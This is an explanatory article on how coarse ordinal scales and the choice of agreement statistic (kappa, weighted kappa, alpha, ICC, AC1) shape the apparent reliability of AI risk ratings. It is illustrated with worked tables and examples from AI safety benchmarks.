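# Coarse rating scales in AI risk assessment and the agreement they appear to show

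## What an AI risk rating measures and what agreement means

An AI risk rating assigns an AI system, one of its outputs or a possible accident to one of a few ordered levels, such as low, medium, high and critical. Companies, regulators and researchers use these ratings to decide which systems need safeguards and which outputs count as harmful. To show that the ratings are trustworthy, they often report how much the raters agreed. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two raters placed at the same level.

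Suppose two assessors review the same medical chatbot and both call the risk of serious harm within a year "high", but one means a 2% chance and the other means 30%. Their ratings would usually be counted as complete agreement. Yet if a safeguard would prevent the harm for a tenth of what the harm would cost, it would be well worth buying at a 30% risk but not at 2%.

### Levels, cut-offs and strictness

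The assessors' labels form an ordinal scale, which means that the levels are ordered but the distances between them are undefined. "High" is above "medium", but by no set amount. Each level stands for a range of a finer-grained underlying quantity, which is a probability in this case and expected harm or capability in others. A cut-off is the point on that quantity where one level ends and the next begins. If "high" covers everything from 1% upwards, both assessors used the word correctly, and the label doesn't show the difference between their probabilities. A coarse scale is an ordinal scale with few levels, each covering a wide range.

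The assessors could also have both chosen "high" while using different cut-offs. Perhaps nobody told them where "high" begins, and the first assessor put the cut-off at 1% while the second put it at 20%. Raters differ in strictness, the general tendency to place cut-offs higher or lower than others do. If the second assessor had also estimated 2%, the two would have chosen different labels. In this case, they agree on "high" only because the difference between their estimates offsets the difference between their cut-offs.

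Most areas of AI risk work use coarse scales. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of language models in mental-health conversations, scores the harm in a counsellor's replies from 1 to 5. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents such as robots, sorts hazards into four severity bands from low to severe. The European Union's AI Act has legal risk tiers, with heavier duties for high-risk systems. AI companies use capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open unprecedented ones.

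Unusually, *CAPSafe* makes its cut-offs public. Two language models scored each hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores and started new bands at 4, 7 and 8.5. "Moderate" therefore spans three points and "high" only one and a half. Many other scales describe each level in words, and each rater decides where the cut-offs fall.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put all these parts into one equation. They had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech on a ten-question form, and analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing:

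$$\log \frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks a level over the one just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of comment $n$, the underlying quantity; $\delta_i$ reflects how extreme question $i$ is; $\alpha_j$ is the strictness of rater $j$; and $\tau_k$ acts as the cut-off between the two levels. (Sachdeva and Boudol call strictness "severity", which in risk work more often describes the harm.) Adding one unit to both $\theta_n$ and $\alpha_j$ leaves the right side unchanged. A worse comment judged by a stricter rater therefore gives the same distribution of answers as a milder comment judged by a more lenient one, so a single rating cannot separate hatefulness from strictness. To estimate strictness, a researcher needs several raters on overlapping cases.

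### From exact agreement to kappa

Exact agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same level. Its weakness is that raters who never looked at the cases would also match now and then. Chance agreement is the exact agreement to expect if the raters rated independently, each using the levels as often as they did. Kappa takes the exact agreement above chance and divides it by the most that the raters could have gained above chance:

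$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is exact agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Two of them, A and C, produce these counts:

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
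| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A and C match on 17 of 20 recordings, so their exact agreement is 0.85. A rates 30% of the recordings "abnormal" and C rates 45%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

In all three disagreements, C says "abnormal" and A says "normal". This is the pattern to expect from two people who rank the recordings in the same order and differ only in strictness. The direction of the disagreements barely affects kappa, which would have been 0.68 if two had gone one way and one the other, a split that looks more like random error.

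The correction for chance can be large. *MHSafeEval* reduced its five harm levels to two, harmful or not, and then compared a model judge (a language model that rates texts in place of people) with two human annotators and with their consensus. Exact agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, and kappa from 0.327 to 0.387. Under the kappa formula, those ranges imply chance agreement between about 64% and 80%, which is what happens when one label is much more common than the other.

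Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so "low" against "medium" counts as much as "low" against "critical". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Its penalty grows either linearly or with the square of the distance, so a three-level gap carries three times the penalty of a one-level gap under the linear rule and nine times under the quadratic rule. Both rules assume distances between levels, which an ordinal scale does not supply.

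Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, an overview of agreement measures for language data, alpha works for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and lets the researcher choose how to measure the distance between ratings. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate how well the parts of a summary fitted together, using a three-level scale. Between the human ratings and those of the model Claude 2.1, exact agreement was 79%, while alpha was 0.42 with the levels treated as unordered categories and 0.60 with their order taken into account. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could misjudge how well the raters agreed. Alpha also has the drawback that it does not distinguish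 a steady bias from random error, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats levels as numbers and gives the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases rated. It therefore depends on the cases as well as the raters. If true differences between cases have a variance of 1 and rating errors have a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If the same raters assess a more uniform batch, with a variance of 0.25 between cases, the ICC falls to 0.5 even though their errors are the same size. Some versions of the ICC measure absolute agreement, while others measure only consistency and are not lowered when one rater scores every case a point higher than a colleague.

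### Agreement, reliability and validity

These statistics measure different things, and researchers often confuse them. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies in health* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical and reliability as the ability of an instrument to distinguish between the people or objects it measures. Two raters who label every system "medium" agree perfectly, but their ratings don't distinguish between the systems. If one rater always rates systems one level higher than the other does, they never agree but still put the systems in the same order.

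Something close to the second situation occurs with model judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 Portuguese-language student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so the judges looked nearly interchangeable on that measure, but they differed in strictness by up to 219 points. The same pattern appears closer to AI risk in *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, where three experts in chemical and biological safety scored samples that a model judge had also scored. The judge's ranking correlated with the experts' average at 0.777 on one set of items and 0.627 on the other, but its scores ran 23.8 and 18.4 points higher. A judge's correlation with experts is therefore a poor guide to which side of a cut-off it will put a case on.

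A rating is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which neither agreement nor reliability can establish. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested this with a language model that read 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation. The model rated, from 0 to 5, the concern each text expressed about AI safety, rights and explainability. Its ratings barely changed over five runs, with ICCs above 0.99. The organisations and individuals behind the submissions had also answered survey questions on the same topics, but the model's ratings correlated with those answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The survey is an imperfect comparison, because it asked how concerned people were, while the model picked up how prominently a public text voiced concern. The model may well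 have measured something stable and real, but it did not measure what the survey measured, and the high ICCs did not reveal this difference.

Agreement can be high even when the scale does not work. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models reached an alpha of 0.758 on the question about violence, but the fitted cut-offs for that question were out of order, so a higher level did not consistently take more hatefulness to reach than the level below it. James adds that oversimplified or biased instructions can also produce high agreement.

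### How an agreement figure misleads

When a level is wide, raters with estimates as different as 2% and 30% can both choose it. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, scores harm from 0 to 10 and groups the scores from 7 to 10 as lethal or catastrophic. A rater who foresees one death and a rater who foresees thousands can both choose that band. Capability levels can be just as wide. OpenAI placed several earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High for cybersecurity. The next level, Critical, includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, so everything between the two thresholds counts as High. Merging levels widens them further. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it cannot recover the differences within a level because it is calculated from the labels alone.

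Checks on a scale can also miss differences within a band. *CAPSafe* reports that when people ranked the hazards in 30 pairs, their rankings matched the bands in 93.3% of cases. The two hazards in each pair came from different bands, so the result supports the order of the bands but doesn't show how much the hazards within one band differ.

Counting near misses as agreement also inflates the figure. Suppose two raters score harm on a five-point scale and come within one point of each other 80% of the time. Two people who picked at random among all five levels would do so 52% of the time. If they avoided the extremes and picked at random among 2, 3 and 4, they would do so 78% of the time. Agreement within one point on a five-point scale therefore means little without the chance figure for comparison.

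The same label can also mean different things to different raters. Researchers have studied this most closely for probability words. As *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* illustrates, "likely" can mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* drew on 24 studies in which people put numbers to such words. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, with wide variation both between and within studies. Language models have a similar problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), they ranked the words in the same order as people do, but the number for "possible" varied more across models than the number for any other expression.

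Publishing a definition solves only part of the problem at best. The US intelligence services officially define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines.

Raters can also give the same number but apply it to different events. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a chatbot causes a minor harm in one conversation out of a million and holds twelve million conversations a year, the probability of harm is negligible per conversation but close to certain per year. Given the same facts, one lawyer could call the risk low and another high, and two who both write "low" may mean different things.

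All of this makes agreement look better than it is, or at least makes it less informative, but a coarse scale can also create disagreement. If "high" starts at 1%, assessors who estimate 0.9% and 1.1% choose different labels, while assessors who estimate 1.1% and 30% choose the same one. How often this happens depends on where the cases lie. If levels are three points wide, cases are spread evenly along the scale, and two raters' scores always differ by half a point, the raters will choose different levels in one case out of six. They will do so far more often if the cases cluster around a cut-off. Weighted kappa reduces much of the penalty for these disagreements on a five-level scale, because it counts disagreements between nearby levels less heavily, but it can't do this on a two-level scale, where every disagreement is the largest possible.

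## How the number of levels changes the agreement figure

Suppose two raters have each placed the same 100 AI incidents on a five-level harm scale. The rows show the first rater's levels and the columns show the second rater's:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **2** | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **3** | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| **4** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
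| **5** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The raters chose the same level for the 44 incidents on the diagonal, so exact agreement is 44%. Each rater used every level 20 times, which makes chance agreement 5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 20%. Kappa is then (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30. Their ratings differ by one level for 44 of the other 56 incidents and by two levels for the remaining 12. The raters therefore came within one level of each other 88% of the time, against 52% by chance.

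Weighted kappa is calculated by dividing the average penalty for disagreement by the average penalty expected by chance, then subtracting the result from one. Under the linear rule, the average penalty is (44 × 1 + 12 × 2) / 100 = 0.68 and the average expected by chance is 1.6, so linear kappa is 0.575. Under the quadratic rule, the average penalty is (44 × 1 + 12 × 4) / 100 = 0.92 and the average expected by chance is 4, so quadratic kappa is 0.77.

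Now suppose that an analyst merges some of the levels after the raters have finished:

| Scale | Exact agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels | 44% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.77 |
| Three levels (1–2, 3, 4–5) | 68% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| Two levels (1–3, 4–5) | 82% | 52% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Exact agreement and kappa rose while quadratic kappa fell, although no rating changed. The three kappas are equal on the two-level scale because raters can disagree by only one level.

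Real ratings can show the same effect. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a general practitioner and a health visitor rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Merging "poor" with "fair" and "good" with "excellent" raises exact agreement from 44% to 71% and kappa from 0.13 to 0.31, but lowers quadratic kappa from 0.35 to 0.31.

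### Why merging raises exact agreement but not always kappa

Merging levels cannot lower exact agreement. Two raters who chose the same level still agree after the merge, and two who chose levels 1 and 2 also count as agreeing if those levels are merged. A scale with only one level would give 100% agreement.

Merging also raises chance agreement, so kappa depends on which of the two rises faster. This is easier to see when kappa is written in terms of disagreement:

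$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

The fraction is observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement. In the five-level table it is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70, so the raters disagreed 70% as often as they would have by chance. Merging two levels removes the disagreements between them from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If the raters confused those two levels unusually often, the merge removes a larger share of the top than of the bottom, so the fraction falls and kappa rises.

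Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, turns this into an exact test, adapted from a 1986 result by Schouten. Merging levels $i$ and $j$ raises kappa if and only if

$$\frac{p_{ij} + p_{ji}}{p_{i+}\,p_{+j} + p_{j+}\,p_{+i}} > \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the first rater put at level $i$ and the second at level $j$, $p_{i+}$ is the share that the first rater put at level $i$, and $p_{+i}$ is the share that the second rater put at level $i$. The left side is the same ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but for this pair of levels only. If the inequality is reversed, merging lowers kappa.

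In the harm table, chance disagreement is 0.08 for every pair of levels. The raters split 12 incidents between levels 1 and 2, which gives a ratio of 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5. That is above 0.70, so merging those levels raises kappa, to 0.39. They split only 4 incidents between levels 1 and 3, for a ratio of 0.5, and merging those levels lowers kappa to 0.28. They split no incidents between levels 1 and 5, so merging those levels leaves exact agreement at 44% but raises chance agreement from 20% to 28%, and kappa falls to 0.22.

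Warrens's theorem is that a table with three or more levels always has one pair of levels whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. The overall ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreement is a weighted average of the ratios for all the pairs, so if some pairs are above it, others must be below. To exclude trivial tables, Warrens requires at least two unequal, non-zero disagreement cells. This condition is slightly too weak, because pairs can have different counts and still have identical ratios.

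For example, suppose that two raters both recognise the correct level in half the cases and guess independently in the other half. In both halves, each rater assigns the three levels 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. For every pair of levels, the raters disagree half as often as chance predicts, although the disagreement cells differ in size (7.5%, 5% and 3% of cases). Kappa is 0.5 whichever levels the analyst merges. If the raters agree perfectly, kappa is 1 and merging levels does not change it.

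The theorem covers categories with no natural order as well as ordinal scales. In one of Warrens's examples, 200 pairs of parents chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49, and merging two of the descriptions changed it to 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which two were merged. Another example compares the occupational status of about 3,500 British fathers and their sons on five levels. Merging neighbouring levels one after another raised kappa from 0.18 to 0.41. Merging levels 1, 3 and 5 into one group and levels 2 and 4 into another lowered it to −0.28.

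Designers of risk scales would merge only neighbouring levels, and the University of York notes explain why this tends to raise kappa. When levels are ordered, a mistaken rating usually lands next to the correct level, so merging neighbours removes many mistakes. But when the correct answer doesn't affect which category a mistake lands in, merging categories tends to lower kappa. In a survey that asked 94 children about coughing, combining "no" with "don't know" raised exact agreement between a questionnaire and an interview from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39.

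If merging two levels raises kappa, that can therefore be a useful warning that raters confuse them, but it is a weaker reason to keep them merged. Warrens cautions against improving a scale on statistical grounds alone, since the shorter scale may be more reliable but make less sense as a measure of the thing rated. If raters confuse "high" with "critical" and only "critical" requires a shutdown, merging the two raises kappa by removing the distinction needed to decide on a shutdown.

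### Linear kappa averages over the cut-offs

A five-level scale has four cut-offs, and each of them could serve as the boundary of a two-level scale. For the harm table, kappa is 0.50 if the analyst splits the scale after level 1, 0.625 after level 2, 0.625 after level 3 and 0.50 after level 4. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, shows that linear kappa is an average of these four numbers, in which the weight of each is its chance disagreement:

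$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.48 \times 0.625 + 0.48 \times 0.625 + 0.32 \times 0.50}{0.32 + 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.32} = 0.575$$

Merging two neighbouring levels removes the cut-off between them from the average. Merging levels 1 and 2 removes one of the lower values in that average, so linear kappa rises to 0.59. Merging levels 2 and 3 removes one of the higher values, so linear kappa falls to 0.55. Plain kappa rises in both cases. Merging neighbouring levels can therefore appear to improve agreement on one statistic and reduce it on the other.

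The same reasoning applies when the researcher assigns unequal distances between levels, as long as merging two levels removes the distance between them and leaves the other distances unchanged. Warrens (2015), in *Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories*, proves this and concludes that, except in tables with a special structure, merging some pair of neighbouring levels raises this kind of kappa and merging another pair lowers it. A researcher who uses this kappa can therefore raise the measured reliability by choosing which levels to merge.

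Agreement can also be much weaker at one cut-off than the average suggests. The 2011 paper uses ratings of 118 tissue slides by two pathologists, on five levels from negative to invasive cancer. Linear kappa is 0.65, but kappa at the four cut-offs is 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. The lowest is for the boundary between cancer still confined to the surface layer and cancer that has begun to invade. The pathologists placed 85% of slides on the same side of this boundary, and in every mismatch the first pathologist gave the more severe rating. Someone who has to act on that boundary needs the 0.46 rather than the overall 0.65.

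### Quadratic kappa and the middle of the scale

Quadratic kappa fell with each merger of levels in the harm table, as it usually does. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic kappa should rise with the number of levels under a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa appeared less sensitive.

One reason is that quadratic kappa is closely related to correlation. When two raters use each level equally often, as in the harm table, it equals the ordinary correlation between their level numbers. Coarse scales weaken correlations because they give the same score to cases that differ. Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper, in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, calculate that measuring two normally distributed quantities on evenly spaced five-point scales reduces a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.44. By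 the same correction factors, two-point scales reduce it from 0.50 to about 0.33.

More levels give raters more opportunities to differ, but Brenner and Kliebsch's result suggests that quadratic kappa normally rises with the number of levels. This makes it harder to blame a low weighted kappa on a long scale. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which rates the severity of errors made by open-weight language models, had two model judges score 60,568 answers on a nine-level scale and obtained a linear kappa of 0.285 and a quadratic kappa of 0.374. The paper attributes the low figures partly to the scale, because nine levels produce less chance agreement than three or five. But for a given amount of observed agreement, less chance agreement makes kappa higher. The paper's other explanation, that the judges react differently to long and hedged answers, is more convincing.

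Quadratic kappa can stay the same even when raters agree on many more incidents at the middle level, which matters for any scale with a "medium" level. If the two raters of the harm table assessed another 100 incidents and both placed every one at level 3, the middle cell would grow from 6 to 106, and exact agreement over the 200 incidents would rise from 44% to 72%. Kappa would rise from 0.30 to 0.53 and linear kappa from 0.575 to 0.66, but quadratic kappa would stay at exactly 0.77.

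Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proves that this happens whenever the number of levels is odd and at least one rater's totals are symmetric, meaning that the rater uses the lowest level as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on. A case that both raters put in the middle level adds nothing to the observed penalty, because they agree on it. With symmetric totals, the expected penalty depends only on how far each rater's scores spread from the middle, so such a case adds nothing to that either. Adding 100 of these cases to the harm table halves the average observed penalty from 0.92 to 0.46 and the average expected penalty from 4 to 2, so their ratio does not change.

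In one of Warrens's examples, exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84% as the middle cell grows, while quadratic kappa stays at 0.50. In another, the raters match on two-thirds of cases and quadratic kappa is zero. Warrens therefore recommends linear kappa for reporting a single figure for an ordinal scale. Quadratic kappa could be defended as a measure of reliability, but readers who take it for a measure of how often raters agree will misread it.

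A kappa that penalizes distant disagreements more heavily can also be high when raters often disagree at one level. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a human reviewer checked a model judge's five-level severity ratings of conversations with language models and corrected 16 ratings, or 13.3% of the sample. Unweighted kappa was 0.80, linear kappa 0.92 and quadratic kappa 0.97. Agreement was 98% at level 1 and 97% at level 5, but the reviewer rejected 15 of the 19 ratings at level 4. The researchers suspect that the judge used level 4 as a default for ambiguous cases. Quadratic kappa was still high because most of the corrections were small and most of the cases were at the ends of the scale.

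Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. In the University of York's version, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "good". The five-level harm table would then show fair agreement by plain kappa, moderate by linear kappa and good by quadratic kappa. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for Tables*, compares seven versions of weighted kappa for three-level scales and concludes that they measure the same thing to different extents, so the same bands cannot apply to all of them.

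### Two raters whose estimates never change

A simple model shows how these figures relate to the underlying quantity. Suppose two raters estimate the expected harm of each incident on a continuous scale, and their estimates are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. Both raters then use the same cut-off to label each incident "low" or "high".

If the cut-off is at the median, each rater labels half the incidents "high". Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the probability that both estimates fall below the median when their correlation is $\rho$. It is 1/4 + arcsin($\rho$) / 2π. The probability that both fall above it is the same, so exact agreement is

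$$p_o = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.6)}{\pi} = 0.705$$

Chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.705 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.41.

For other cut-offs there is no such short formula, but a computer can evaluate an integral that Meyer also gives. If $c$ is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean and $q$ is the share of incidents that each rater places above it, the probability that both raters choose "high" is

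$$P_{\text{both}} = q^2 + \int_0^{\rho} \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{c^2}{1 + r}\right) dr$$

The first term is what chance alone would give, and the integral is what the correlation adds. Exact agreement is then $1 - 2q + 2P_{\text{both}}$. For a cut-off that isolates the top 5% of estimates, $c$ is 1.645 and $P_{\text{both}}$ is 0.0155, which gives an exact agreement of 93.1%. The following table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs:

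| Share each rater labels "high" | Exact agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of one rater's "high" cases that the other also labels "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.5% | 50.0% | 0.41 | 70% |
| 20% | 79.8% | 68.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| 5% | 93.1% | 90.5% | 0.27 | 31% |
| 1% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 0.18 | 19% |

The correlation between the raters' estimates is 0.6 in every row, but moving the cut-off from the median to the top 5% raises exact agreement considerably and lowers kappa. The last column may matter most to someone who uses the label to find dangerous cases. Even with 93% exact agreement, the second rater disagrees with more than two-thirds of the first rater's "high" labels, because the two agree almost entirely on incidents that both consider ordinary.

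Statisticians disagree about whether the fall in kappa for rare labels is a flaw or a fair description, and some prefer statistics that correct for chance differently, such as AC1. The choice of statistic can change the agreement figure more than merging levels does. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 used a four-level scale to rate how far each piece of advice displaced the user's goal. Their quadratic kappa was 0.593, and 93% of their ratings were within one level of each other. The researchers base their findings on a two-level version, for which they report an AC1 of 0.718.

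The judges' apparent improvement in agreement on the two-level scale comes from the change of statistic from quadratic kappa to AC1. GPT-4.1 called 30.9% of the advice displaced and Kimi-K2 called 20.4% displaced. Together with the AC1 figure, these shares imply an exact agreement of about 83% and an ordinary two-level kappa of about 0.55, slightly below the four-level quadratic kappa.

If only the number of levels changes in the normal model, from two levels of equal size to five, exact agreement falls from 70.5% to 36% and kappa from 0.41 to 0.20. Linear kappa falls only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.39, while quadratic kappa rises from 0.41 to 0.55. As more levels of equal size are added, quadratic kappa would approach 0.58, the correlation between the two raters' rankings. Brenner and Kliebsch described this pattern. A two-level study with 70% agreement and a five-level study with 36% agreement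 could therefore have used equally good raters.

### What merging discards

Coarser scales inflate exact agreement and can move kappa in either direction, but they always discard information about differences between the levels they combine. The two-level version of the harm table has an exact agreement of 82%. From that table alone, exact agreement on the original five levels could be anything from 0%, if the raters never chose the same level, to 82%, if they chose the same level whenever they chose the same half of the scale. The best number of levels depends on how finely raters can judge, but an analyst who keeps the original ratings can always merge them later.

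Merging levels limits what a study can claim about its scale. *MHSafeEval* concludes from a two-level comparison with human experts that its five-level scoring captures clinically meaningful distinctions in harm. But the comparison counted every score of 2 or more as harmful, so it tested only the cut-off between levels 1 and 2. If the judge had picked at random among levels 2 to 5 for each dialogue it scored as harmful, its agreement with the experts would have been exactly the same.

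Merging levels can even change which rater looks best. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests model judges that assess how AI agents use software tools. The judges could give a verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers compared these verdicts with answers computed by a program. They then tried a two-level scale by changing each 0.5 to whichever verdict matched the program's answer. QwQ-32B ranked first on the three-level scale and GPT-OSS-20B on the two-level one, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03. This merging rule was unusually generous, since a judge could gain credit by hedging. Even so, the 0.5 verdicts contained information about when each judge was unsure, and the researchers recommend keeping the third level.

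An analyst can also choose the scale and the statistic after seeing the results. For the original harm table, an analyst could correctly report 44% agreement, 88% agreement within one level, a kappa of 0.30 or a weighted kappa of 0.77. Merging levels adds a fifth option, 82% agreement. The University of York notes advise setting the weights in advance and stating which ones were used. The same precaution makes sense for merging levels, and publishing the full table of ratings lets readers calculate the other figures.

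## Choosing an agreement statistic when most cases get the same rating

Severe harms are rare, so raters put most AI outputs and incidents at the lowest level of a scale. Suppose that two raters label 100 chatbot conversations as "low" or "high" risk:

| | B: high | B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: high** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **A: low** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The raters chose the same label for 92 conversations, so exact agreement is 92%. Nearly all of those matches are "low", though. Each rater chose "high" six times, and they coincided only twice. Specific agreement brings this out by treating each level separately. In the notation of Warrens's test for merging levels, specific agreement on level $k$ is

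$$\frac{2p_{kk}}{p_{k+} + p_{+k}}$$

This gives 4/12, or 33%, for "high" and 180/188, or 96%, for "low". *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends these two figures as the most informative summary of a two-level table.

Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Because both raters used "high" equally often, kappa can also be calculated from the "high" ratings alone. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, both raters would choose "high" for the same case 0.36 times in 100 on average. If they agreed perfectly, they would do so six times. They did so twice, which is 29% of the way from 0.36 to six.

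The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 as an alternative to kappa. It has the same form but a different chance term:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here $q$ is the number of levels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of cases that the raters put at level $k$. With two levels, the chance-agreement term is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

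### What kappa and AC1 measure

In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet bases his chance term on the argument that raters recognise most cases and guess only on the hard ones. Kappa's chance term instead treats every rating as if it were independent of the other rater's. Guesses can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters used the levels. For two levels his estimate is 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of all ratings at one level. It is highest when the raters split the cases evenly and zero when every case gets the same label. In the conversation example, the estimate is 22.6 guesses in 100 cases. Guesses match half the time, so about 11.3 conversations count as agreement by chance. Removing them leaves 88.7 conversations, and the raters agreed on 80.7 of these, or 91%.

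The statistics therefore answer different questions. The last column below shows what each would be if the raters had used "high" just as often but their ratings had been unrelated:

| Statistic | Question it answers | Value | Value for unrelated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do the raters give the same label? | 92% | 89% |
| Specific agreement on "high" | When one rater says "high", how often does the other? | 33% | 6% |
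| Kappa | How far are the ratings from unrelated, on the way to perfect agreement? | 0.29 | 0 |
| AC1 | How often do the raters agree once estimated lucky matches are removed? | 0.91 | 0.87 |

When most cases get the same rating, AC1 is close to the exact agreement rate because its chance term shrinks as one label becomes rarer. For very rare harms, it hardly corrects for chance agreement.

### Is a low kappa a flaw?

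Critics of kappa call it a paradox that raters can agree on more than 90% of cases and still get a low score. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, illustrate this with three invented teams, each estimating the experience of seven pilots. Nearly all of one team's pilots are beginners, and its three members give identical ratings for six of the seven, yet its Krippendorff's alpha is zero. Another team disagrees about all seven pilots but scores highest, because its pilots range widely in experience.

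A related objection is that kappa gives raters no credit for knowing that a condition is rare. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that raters may choose one label for most cases because they correctly recognise that it fits. Kappa's model, in which raters always guess, then describes their behaviour poorly.

Quarfoot and Levine also simulated eight raters scoring 100 cases on a nine-level scale. They kept the pattern of differences between the raters fixed and varied how the cases were spread over the levels. For one pattern of close agreement, alpha ranged from 0.43 to 0.94, while AC2 ranged only from 0.87 to 0.92. But when the other raters' scores did not depend on the first rater's, alpha and the kappas were near zero more consistently than AC2 was. Quarfoot and Levine treat an index as robust if it is unaffected by the mix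 of cases, but researchers disagree about whether an index should be.

Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. They point out that for two levels, AC1's "chance agreement" is the *disagreement* expected from two unrelated raters who use each label at the same rate as each other. In the conversation example, kappa's chance term is 0.887 and AC1's is 0.113, which add up to 1. If exact agreement stays the same, kappa therefore falls and AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer. Vach and Gerke consider the fall in kappa correct because high agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates.

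They also show that AC1 can be high when raters agree as little as possible given how often each uses each rating. If two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree that a case is negative, they still agree on 80% of cases, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. In the conversation example, AC1 would still be 0.86 if the raters had never chosen "high" for the same conversation.

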